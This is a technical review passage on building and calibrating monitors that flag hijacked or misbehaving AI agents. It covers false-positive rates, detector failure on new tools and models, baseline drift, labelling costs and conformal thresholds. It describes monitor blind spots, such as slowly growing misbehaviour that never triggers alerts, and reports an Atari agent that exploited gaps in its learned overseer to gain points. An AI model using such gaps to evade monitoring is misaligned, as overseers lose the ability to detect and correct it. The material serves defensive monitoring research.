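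Evaluations should also state the tool coverage, since new tools can change both the ranking of the detectors and their false-positive rates.

### When mostly false alerts are still useful

How much precision a monitor needs depends on what happens when it raises an alert. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, that checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. A quick filter screens each of these actions, and a slower check with step-by-step reasoning reviews any that the filter flags. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

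Anthropic doesn't give a base rate. If 1 call in 1,000 were dangerous, the formula would give these precisions:

| Stage | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check cuts false alarms about twentyfold but also lowers recall. Five out of six blocks would still be mistakes, but Anthropic considers this tolerable because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. If each false alarm ended the session, the same rate would be a serious problem for long tasks. Recall was measured on 52 cases, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%.

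The monitor also skips actions that can do little damage, such as reading files. This raises the base rate of harm among the actions it checks, which increases its precision without any change to the classifier.

When alerts send finished runs to a person for review, they should be compared with what that person would find without them. The combined model's 203 alerts contain 15 of the 20 attacks, while 203 runs picked at random would contain about 4. If a missed attack costs the shop more than about 13 reviews do, the alerts are worth reading even though 92% of them are false. At a base rate of 0.1%, a missed attack would have to cost more than 250 reviews do.

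*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which covers malicious commands on ordinary computers, argues for accepting many false alerts because analysts can sift through them, whereas tuning the model to raise fewer could let real attacks through. Axelsson was much more pessimistic about analysts. Studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

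Serious harm is also rare in flagged sessions from real use. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a language model regraded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of the sessions that used the automatic monitor and 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand. These percentages don't exactly measure the flagging system's precision, because it may have flagged sessions for other problems as well.

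A ranking may suit reviewers better than an alarm. The shop could sort each day's runs by score and have someone read the top 20, which keeps the workload fixed whatever the base rate is. Reviewers who know they are reading the day's most suspicious runs, and that most are harmless, have less reason to see the harmless ones as false alarms. This works only if the harm can wait until someone reads the run and bad runs tend to score near the top.

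## Does a baseline survive new tools, tasks and models?

A monitor's recall and false-positive rate could both change when the shop adds tools, takes on new kinds of request or replaces its agent's model. Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors from the previous section on new tools, new tasks and a new benchmark. The evidence on new models comes from other studies.

### New tools

Tool coverage is the share of tool calls at test time whose tool appeared in the training data:

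tool coverage = calls to tools that appeared in training / all calls

If the shop adds a gift-card tool and a courier tool, and 1,500 of the next 10,000 calls go to these two, coverage is 85%. Coverage is measured by calls, so a shop could double its number of tools and still have high coverage if the agent rarely used the new ones.

Abbasi and colleagues lowered coverage by hiding a random selection of AgentDrift's 103 tool names in the test runs, leaving everything else unchanged. They kept the thresholds from training:

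| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model (ignores tool names) | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined model (adds tool counts) | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model (reads tool names in order) | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

Hiding all the names reversed the ranking of the detectors. The original order still held at 78% coverage. At 48%, the combined model had fallen to 0.825, about level with the behaviour model, and the sequence model no longer led the combined model. A company that chose the sequence model for its high test score could therefore have the worst of the three once most of its agent's calls went to new tools.

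The cause is that no training run contained an unknown tool. The sequence model represents each tool by 32 numbers, which it learns in training. All unknown tools share one extra set of 32 numbers, which never acquired useful values, so the model's response to an unknown tool is close to arbitrary. In a related test, where a whole domain of tools was new, these numbers multiplied the typical good run's estimated odds of being an attack several hundredfold.

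The combined model has a milder form of the same problem. A run that uses only new tools has a count of zero for every known tool, which no training run had. Given the model's weights, these zeros add the same amount to every such run's score, multiplying the estimated odds of an attack by about 5 to 7. Scores rise for good runs as well as bad ones, so the false-positive rate rises. The ranking gets worse because only the behavioural features still distinguish the runs, and the model learned weights for them that work best alongside the tool counts.

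The remedy is to hide some tool names during training as well. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced each name with the "unknown tool" marker 20% of the time, the sequence model's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. With all tools known, its AUROC was 0.943, so the change did not reduce performance there. With no tools known, its AUROC was 0.794, up from 0.674 but still below the behaviour model's.

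These results may exaggerate the problem. The behaviour model's stability depends largely on the length of tool results, which differs between good and bad runs because of how AgentDrift was made. In recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, holding back one group of tools at a time did not consistently make the combined model perform worse than the behaviour model.

A real new tool also has a readable name, which a detector can use if it converts the text of each step into numbers that capture its meaning. A new gift-card tool would then lie close to other payment tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, built to DriftNet's design. When they held back whole domains with all their tools, its AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959, but its threshold failed. In three domains the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%, and in the other two recall fell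 to 62% and 35%. A monitor can therefore still rank runs well in a new setting while its alerts become much less reliable.

When an agent gets a new tool, a person can sometimes adapt the baseline by hand. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied attacks that plant a false rule in an agent's memory, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on certain emails. A classifier learned to recognise an agent that looks something up in its memory and then sends an email. When the agent instead leaked information through a document-sharing tool, the classifier caught none of 37 successful attacks. After Leong relabelled the sharing tool as the email tool, it caught all 37. The result is modest because the relabelled runs matched the learned pattern almost by definition, but it suggests that a team should map each new tool to its closest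 existing one until it has new training data.

### New tasks

In the audit, new tasks with familiar tools had little effect on the detectors' performance. Abbasi and colleagues kept 35 AgentDrift tasks out of the training data and tested the detectors on them. The AUROC rose by 0.023 for the combined model and fell by 0.020 for the sequence model, both within the margin of error.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* reports a much larger effect on RAS-Eval, the security benchmark with 80 tasks. It compares a random split, which puts runs of the same task in both the training and test sets, with a task-disjoint split, which keeps all runs of a task in the same set.

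| What the classifier used | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a code for the arguments, length of the result | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Meaning of the arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The random split inflated the first score by 25.8 points (on a scale where 100 is perfect) and the second by 10.1.

Tools are a better guide to the task in RAS-Eval than in AgentDrift. Tasks in RAS-Eval use different subsets of the tools, so a classifier can recognise a task from its tools and learn how that task's runs were labelled. The code for the arguments probably makes this easier, because identical arguments always have the same code. In AgentDrift, all tasks within a domain share one set of tools, so it is harder to identify the task from them. A classifier that used only tool counts scored 0.777 on AgentDrift's ordinary test and 0.788 on the unseen tasks.

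The shop's agent uses the same thirteen tools for everything, so it is more like AgentDrift. A general assistant that sets alarms with one group of tools and searches databases with another is more like RAS-Eval.

A monitor that reads text can still do worse on new tasks, even when the tools are the same. On the customer-service runs from *τ²-Bench*, Advani's best word-frequency classifier for false claims of success scored 0.940 with a random split but 0.825 on unseen tasks. The words it uses include names and products specific to particular tasks.

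Moving to a new domain was harder still. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the averages to between 0.79 and 0.83.

### A different benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors trained on AgentDrift on 392 good and 2,294 hijacked runs from AgentDojo. Tool coverage was only 7.5%. As a control, they trained the same detectors on AgentDojo itself and tested them on AgentDojo tasks they had not seen:

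| Detector | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| DriftNet's design | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed close to chance. The combined model flagged 22.4% of the good runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, while the text model flagged none. The control shows that the detectors could have learned to tell AgentDojo's good runs from its hijacked ones, so the runs themselves don't explain the poor results.

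New tools can't be the whole explanation, because the text model and DriftNet's design also failed, and neither has an untrained "unknown tool" input. The benchmarks also differ in how the runs were produced, how the attacks were written and what counts as a hijacked run. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which matters most.

The text model's score of 0.996 is also weaker evidence that it can detect hijacked agents than it seems. Five fixed phrases from the attackers' instructions appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in no good run, and simply searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. But they also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the agent didn't carry out the attack, so they mainly show that an attack was present.

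AlignmentCheck, the prompted language model that checks whether each action serves the user's request, did far better, even though it was not trained on either benchmark. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be slightly inflated, because Meta, which released the monitor, had evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined the prompt for that benchmark.

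Most of its alerts would still be false if attacks were rare. With Llama, the released rule flagged 90.0% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would catch 18 of the 20 attacks in 1,000 runs and raise about 170 false alerts, a precision of 0.096. With Sonnet, the false-positive rate was only 3.8%, and the precision at the same attack rate would be 0.320. But the same monitor with Sonnet had flagged 31.3% of the harmless runs in AgentDrift, so a company couldn't predict its false-alarm rate from either benchmark alone.

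Other language-model judges have done much worse. One scored 0.433 on the silent failures in SILENT-Bench, and none of Advani's exceeded 0.65 on τ²-Bench. Advani also tested three judges on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. The judges saw only the agent's calls. Reminding them that reading data doesn't change anything raised GPT-4o's score from 0.39 to 0.54, the highest on AppWorld, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.27.

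The likely reason is that these judges had to answer a different question. A hijacked agent usually does something nobody asked for, which a reader can see by comparing the action with the request. Whether a task succeeded depends on the state of a database, which the log may not show. AlignmentCheck would therefore probably catch an agent that emails a customer's address to a stranger, but it might miss a return filed without confirmation, because the return fits what the customer was asking about.

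### New models

Changing the model can alter harmless behaviour enough to make a monitor useless. Leong ran the memory-lookup classifier on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. Each agent had to write a status email to its team, and in most sessions its memory held a few ordinary facts. The classifier flagged every session in which the agent looked up a fact before sending the email, and no others.

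Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually checked their memory before sending the email, and the classifier flagged 76% to 100% of their harmless sessions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two other OpenAI models sent the email without checking, and it flagged none of their harmless sessions. A team that tested this monitor with GPT-4.1 would see no false alarms, but after switching to Gemini it would see them in most harmless sessions. The monitor would also be flagging the more careful behaviour, since checking memory first is safer than sending the email without checking.

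Even a single model's behaviour can depend on its tools. GPT-4.1 skipped the lookup when it had to request a fact by its exact name, but when Leong gave it a tool that searches memory by meaning, it searched before sending in 82.5% of harmless sessions.

Updates from the same company can change behaviour just as much. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) gave agents access to records of their earlier work. GPT-5.4 consulted these records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 consulted them 6.41 times, although both made about 13 calls per task to their working environment.

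Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, found similar shifts in 143,209 runs by coding agents:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Actions per run | 24.4 | 12.8 |
| Reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8: low to highest | Actions per run | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Surrounding software of Claude Opus 4.7: generic to Claude Code | Edits made with a dedicated editing tool | 37.0% | 92.4% |

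The last row shows that tool coverage can fall without any new model or task, simply because different software offers the model different tools.

These habits are distinctive enough to identify an agent. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each of 111 combinations of model, software and settings using eight measures, such as the share of actions spent reading files, but excluding tool names, run length and success. They could recognise a combination from its work on a different set of code repositories 85% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Differences in the mix of tasks may have helped. Even so, a monitor that learns from one model's runs could easily learn that model's habits along with whatever distinguishes good runs from bad ones.

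How much a change of model reduces a trained detector's accuracy seems to depend on how many models it was trained on. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors to find agents with hidden malicious behaviour. Detectors trained on one model were right 92.7% of the time on that model and 49.2% on the five others, where guessing would give 50%. Training on all six models gave 89.8% accuracy. The size of the drop is doubtful, however, because the attacks were synthetic and many features measured timing, which also depends on each provider's hardware.

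Detectors trained on several models performed much better on an unfamiliar one. Advani's classifier averaged 0.913 on a model family left out of training, only slightly below the 0.940 with all eight families included. The tasks were the same, which may have helped. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a detector trained on runs from five models had an F1 of 0.767 on a sixth, compared with 0.793 when the training data included that model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.483 on the same runs without any training.

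Monitors transfer less well between models released further apart in time. When Advani trained a classifier on runs by 2024 models and tested it on the newer ones, its AUROC was at most 0.73. A team that wants its monitor to keep working after the next model update could run the same test tasks with several current models and train on all of them. If the monitor learns only normal behaviour, this would also widen what it counts as normal, so it would probably miss more attacks.

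### When to rebuild

A model change is the obvious time to rebuild a baseline. Under the agent-management framework proposed in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a company would suspend its agent whenever the provider releases a new model version. It would then discard the old reference and the stored recent runs, build a new reference, and restart the agent only after it passed validation. This is safe, but the downtime is expensive for a company that depends on its agent. Sanna suggests retraining every quarter and immediately after major updates.

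A schedule based on announcements will miss some changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Leong had a similar problem when the false-positive rate in one document-sharing test differed about 44-fold between two dates. The agents had changed how often they completed the task, but Leong couldn't explain the change because neither log recorded which version of the model had answered. The shop should log the exact version wherever the provider reveals it.

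The shop could also repeat a fixed set of test requests every week and compare the results. It would need to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. When Badertdinov and Golubev compared two halves of the same agent's runs, at least one of six measures differed by more than the expected margin in 31% of comparisons, and at least three did in only 0.8%. When they compared different models with nearly equal success rates, at least three measures differed in 97% of pairs. A change in several measures at once is therefore a much better reason to rebuild the baseline than a change in one.

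Resetting the alert threshold takes less work than rebuilding the baseline, but it is a poor substitute. It can control the number of alerts, but it can't fix a model that no longer reliably ranks attacks above normal runs. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabelled runs from a new domain and reset each threshold to restore the old share of alerts. This cut the combined model's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, but the sequence model's recall fell to 12–27% when 2% of the runs were attacks.

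Rebuilding the baseline too quickly is also risky, because behaviour may be unsettled just after a change. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, agents averaged 10.7 rounds of tool use per task before their environment changed, 12.7 on the first affected task and 11.2 by the fourth. With a baseline recorded on the first day, the temporary extra work would count as normal. The shop could set stricter thresholds while it collects better data. *MI9* (2025), another framework for monitoring agents, recommends this for agents with little history.

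A moving baseline, like the 30-day window in Boomi's monitor, avoids these decisions, but misbehaviour that grows slowly may never trigger an alert. Suppose the shop's agent skips the customer's confirmation in 1% of returns in the first week, 2% in the second, and so on. The shop compares each week with the average of the previous four and raises an alert if the rate has risen by more than 3 percentage points. The rise is always 2.5 points, so the shop never gets an alert, even when the agent is skipping half of all confirmations. With the first four weeks as a fixed baseline, the shop would get an alert in week 6.

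A simulation in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) also supports using a fixed reference. The simulated agents had eight kinds of action, one of them forbidden. Their behaviour first shifted among the permitted actions, and the forbidden one became common only later. A monitor that compared the whole mix of actions with a fixed expected mix raised an alarm before one that counted forbidden actions. The researchers built the early shift into the simulation, so the result doesn't show that real misbehaviour begins with such a shift.

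Some drift may still go undetected. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied reinforcement-learning agents with a monitor that tracked errors in predicting what would happen next. The monitor never detected disturbances that swung evenly above and below zero. A standard statistical test for gradual change was no better, because it raised false alarms in more than 95% of drift-free cases.

A fixed reference also raises alerts about legitimate changes, so someone has to decide which changes to accept. *MI9* proposes adopting a new baseline only when a change in the agent's goals matches a consistent change in its behaviour. If the shop starts to offer exchanges without a receipt, that would explain more exchanges but not more skipped confirmations. *MI9* also monitors for manipulation of the goals themselves, because an attacker who changed them could get bad behaviour accepted as normal.

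The shop can reduce the risk further by keeping its original trusted runs and some known harmful ones. Before it adopts a new baseline, it should check the outcomes of some of the new runs and score the known harmful runs again. If a refund to the wrong customer used to raise an alert and no longer does, the new baseline may be treating that behaviour as normal.

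## How many human labels does it take to train a monitor?

A team that rebuilds its baseline after every model update needs someone to check the new runs each time. A 2017 experiment with video games produced a simple formula for how long this labelling takes, which depends heavily on how rare harm is in the runs people read.

### Four hours of watching

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted a reinforcement-learning agent to learn Atari games without ever making a disastrous move. Such an agent normally learns to avoid a bad move only after making it, so they slowed the game down and had a person watch an untrained agent for about four hours. Whenever the agent was about to make a disastrous move, the person blocked it, the game received a safe move instead, and the agent got a penalty.

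The program recorded every situation, the move the agent proposed and whether the person blocked it. The researchers used these records to train a small neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person for the rest of the agent's training.

They chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game:

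| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

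Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by exploiting gaps in the Blocker. If it died at the right moment, it could replay part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. With an early version of the Blocker, the agent learned after 16 million frames to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently didn't classify this unusual position as dangerous, and the agent died an average of 0.002 times per frame.

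The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames. After they retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell twentyfold to 0.0001. Part of this may be luck, since the agent finds such gaps by random exploration. Still, the original labelling took hours, so rechecking old labels may be a better use of a person's time than adding new ones.

The Blocker trained on the Pong labels also stopped every catastrophe by agents with different designs, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But all these agents played on the same screen with the same few moves, and the rule was very simple. A monitor for language-model agents has to handle much larger differences between models.

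### What the harmful examples cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labelling time as follows:

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. The person's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

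The agent attempted so many catastrophes because it was new. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it tried to go there only about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with an agent like that, teaching the Blocker the same simple rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds of labelling, or about 333 eight-hour working days.

A nearly random agent therefore produces harmful examples quickly, but only where it is likely to cause harm by chance. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for all three barriers would have taken 70 hours of labelling. They avoided this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the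 right.

In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent can die by walking off a ledge, but agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. A person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

The same problem would arise in the shop. Suppose that labelling a run takes 30 seconds and that the classifier needs 120 harmful runs. Since 30 × 120 seconds is one hour, the labelling time in hours equals the number of runs per harmful run:

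| Source of runs | Kind of harm | Runs per harmful run | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Refund without approval | 100 | 100 hours |
| Random policy | Theft of addresses | 28,561 | 28,561 hours |
| The shop's real agent | Any | 1,000 | 1,000 hours |

The figure for thefts is 13⁴, which assumes four particular calls in a row from a choice of thirteen tools, with the arguments supplied. So the random policy is the cheapest source of unapproved refunds and a hopeless source of thefts. (Whether its clumsy behaviour makes good training data is a separate problem, as the discussion of random negatives showed.)

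Harm that takes deliberate steps would be quicker to stage. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively early on, or training an agent in a simulation to seek out catastrophes. Similarly, the shop could have people or another model attack a test copy of its agent.

### Fewer harmful examples

The 120 catastrophes in the formula may also be more than some classifiers need. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested classifiers with one to ten bad examples, using many normal examples improved recall as well as AUROC. On spam, using 1,750 normal emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised recall by an average of 9 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate.

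Several of their classifiers gave the two classes equal total weight, so the normal examples didn't outweigh the bad ones. With 5 spam emails and 1,750 normal ones, for example, each spam email counts 350 times as much as a normal one. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra normal examples no longer improved the AUROC.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write new spam based on the real examples. Adding one synthetic email for each real one raised the AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. But when synthetic emails brought the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, performance usually got worse. The classifiers seem to have learned the model's style, as happened with the constructed failures described earlier. Some of the synthetic emails were also very similar to each other.

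If ten harmful examples were enough for the experienced Pong agent, the labelling time would fall from 110 days to about 9. With five real examples and five written ones, it would be less than 5 days. Both are still long for such a simple rule, because finding each real example takes 100,000 observations.

Ten examples may also be too few for a monitor of agents. Even for spam, the benefit of extra normal emails didn't clearly carry over to text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall fell by 3 percentage points.

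A small number of labels from the setting where the monitor will be used can help a lot. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes classifiers that detect high-stakes conversations. In new settings, they had a mean AUROC of 0.91 but caught only about 43% of these conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting raised the mean AUROC to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. An organisation that buys a ready-made monitor therefore has good reason to label a few hundred of its own runs.

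### Letting the monitor choose what to label

A person who labels runs in the order they arrive spends nearly all their time on harmless ones. In active learning, a program chooses which examples the person labels. *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple version in which the program shows an expert the case with the highest anomaly score, the expert says whether it is a true anomaly, and the program adjusts the scores before choosing the next case. With 60 to 100 labels, this always uncovered more true anomalies than labelling cases in a fixed order of anomaly score.

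Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues simplified the adjustment in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (2018). Their method starts from an Isolation Forest, a detector made of many decision trees. Each tree splits the data at random, for example into refunds above and below $400, and keeps splitting until every case is alone. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after a few splits, so a short path through the tree means a high anomaly score.

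Each branch starts with a length of 1. When the expert calls a case harmless, the simplest version of the method adds 1 to every branch on that case's path. When the expert calls a case harmful, it subtracts 1 from each branch on the path, with a minimum length of 0.

Suppose the school's return of thirty lamps ends up alone after four branches. The shop's reviewer marks it as harmless, so its path length rises from 4 to 8. Another large return shares three of those branches and has one of its own, so its path length rises from 4 to 7 and it drops down the ranking too. If the reviewer had marked the first return as harmful, the second one's path length would have fallen to 1, and it would probably have come up for review soon.

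Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on logs from three computers that a team of professional attackers had broken into. The malicious items were processes, files and network connections. The table shows how many items an analyst had to review, on average, before finding the first malicious one:

| Computer | Malicious items | Reviews, fixed ranking | Reviews, with feedback | Reviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
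| 1 | 42 of 137,000 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 40 |
| 2 | 51 of 372,000 | 61.8 | 8.1 | 54 |
| 3 | 51 of 78,000 | 41.4 | 21.0 | 20 |

Picking items at random would have taken between about 1,500 and 7,200 reviews, so most of the reduction comes from having an anomaly score. Feedback then cut the remaining reviews by half or more. Every label before the first harmful item is found must be "harmless", so this improvement came entirely from ruling out harmless anomalies. A team that has never caught its agent doing harm could therefore still benefit from labelling.

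The analyst in these tests was a program that looked up the correct answer, whereas real reviewers make mistakes. Even 500 reviews uncovered only a minority of the malicious items on each computer, because many of these items behaved fairly normally. A reviewer who works from the top of a ranking rarely sees such items, so the labels are also a poor sample for measuring recall.

Both methods were also designed to find as many anomalies as possible in a fixed collection, rather than to train a classifier for future runs. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to data that keeps arriving, checking for drift and adapting the detector when it occurs.

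Saunders and colleagues proposed something similar for watching an agent as it acts. The person could take a break while the agent is in familiar, safe situations and return when it approaches something new. But the program that decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is close to the problem the monitor was supposed to solve.

### Calibrating on trusted runs alone

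A monitor that learns only normal behaviour still needs a threshold. Conformal calibration uses trusted runs to set one that guarantees a maximum false-positive rate, however good or bad the monitor's scores are.

Suppose the shop sets aside *n* trusted runs that it didn't use to build the monitor, and then a new good run arrives. If the new run comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of coming first is 1/(*n* + 1).

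If the monitor raises an alert only when a run scores higher than all *n* calibration runs, its false-positive rate is 1/(*n* + 1). A higher threshold can't guarantee a lower rate unless the monitor never raises an alert, because the shop has no data on how often good runs score above the highest one it has seen. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% or lower therefore requires at least 99 calibration runs, and 0.1% requires at least 999. The 10% rate that Naagarajan and Streif accepted would require only 9.

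Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the general formula, shown here for scores where higher means stranger:

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alert if *p* is at or below the target rate. With 999 calibration runs and a target of 1%, it flags a new run if nine or fewer of them score at least as high.

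At 30 seconds per run, checking 99 runs takes 50 minutes and checking 999 takes a little over 8 hours. Both are far less than the 1,000 hours the shop would need to collect 120 harmful runs from its real agent.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, however. As Bates and colleagues explain, it holds on average over all the calibration sets that a company might have drawn, and a company has only one. With 99 runs, the actual false-positive rate exceeds 1% if none of them happens to be among the strangest 1% of good runs. The chance of that is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. The table shows how more runs narrow the range:

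| Calibration runs | Threshold for a 1% target | Actual false-positive rate in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 10th highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A team that sets its threshold at the highest score from 299 normal runs can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need 2,995 runs.

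A larger calibration set also reduces the effect of checking mistakes. If the checker misses one harmful run, that run could set the threshold by itself in a set of 99 runs, but would move it by at most one place in the ranking in a set of 999.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how the calibration set's size affects a classifier for malicious and unwanted emails, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6% at every size they tried, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 harmless emails to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000 examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt.

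### What the guarantee leaves out

Calibration controls false alarms, but it can make a monitor miss much of what it should catch. GPT-4o, one of the classifiers Bista and colleagues tested, gave the emails only ten different scores. No threshold can separate emails with the same score, so the classifier had to flag all or none of the emails with a given score. Meeting the 1% target for false positives reduced its recall from 89% to 56%, with an actual false-positive rate of only 0.1%. In a separate test with more varied answers, averaging three answers per email produced 105 different scores and a recall of 73%.

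The same problem can stop an agent monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that warn of failure while an agent is still working, with thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of successful runs. Of 48 monitors, 25 never raised an alert on the test runs, because so many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that flagging even that level alone would have exceeded the limit. On τ²-Bench, the best monitors were usable, and one caught 84% of failures while flagging 8.8% of successful runs. On two other benchmarks, monitors caught at most 25% and 31% of failures.

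A company also can't count 100 steps from two runs as 100 separate calibration examples, because the steps within a run depend on each other. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which describes a monitor for two-armed robots, therefore takes only the highest score from each run. The guarantee then requires the runs to be comparable, but not the steps within them.

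Even that condition fails when the work changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) calibrated a monitor that compares texts for similarity, and the monitor flagged none of 192 harmless cases. On harmless cases with new kinds of request and new document formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. The stricter threshold also cut the harmful cases it caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1. The shop would therefore have to collect new calibration runs whenever its customers' requests changed much, no matter how many runs it already had.

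### A guarantee for recall

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to estimate recall without any runs known to be harmful, if the base rate is known. The method requires a set of trusted runs and a set of unchecked runs, some of which are harmful.

Suppose that 2% of the shop's unchecked runs are harmful, and that a threshold flags 5% of the trusted runs and 6.5% of the unchecked ones. Good runs make up 98% of the unchecked set, so they should account for 0.98 × 5% = 4.9 percentage points of its alerts. The other 1.6 points must come from harmful runs. Since harmful runs make up 2% of the set, the monitor catches 1.6 / 2, or 80%, of them:

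recall = (share of unchecked runs flagged − (1 − base rate) × share of trusted runs flagged) / base rate

The shop can now lower the threshold until the estimated recall is high enough. Nobody has to find a single harmful run.

The weakness is that dividing by the base rate magnifies small errors. With 10,000 runs in each set, chance typically shifts the 1.6-point difference by about 0.3 points. Dividing by the 2% base rate turns this into an error of about 16 percentage points in the estimated recall.

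Liu and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. If α is the base rate, ε is the acceptable shortfall in recall and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger shortfall, each set must contain more than this many runs:

n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

With a shortfall of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Runs needed in each set |
|---|---|
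| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 2% | 8.6 million |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion |

If harm is ten times rarer, the shop needs about a hundred times as many runs. At a 2% base rate, it would have to check 8.6 million trusted runs, which would take far longer than finding some harmful ones.

The formula is conservative, and fewer runs often work fairly well. In a simulation with a base rate of 1% and a target recall of 98%, Liu and colleagues reached an average recall of 93% with 10,000 examples in each set and 71% with 100. The guarantee doesn't limit false positives, though. On six standard datasets, the false-positive rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the data and the base rate.

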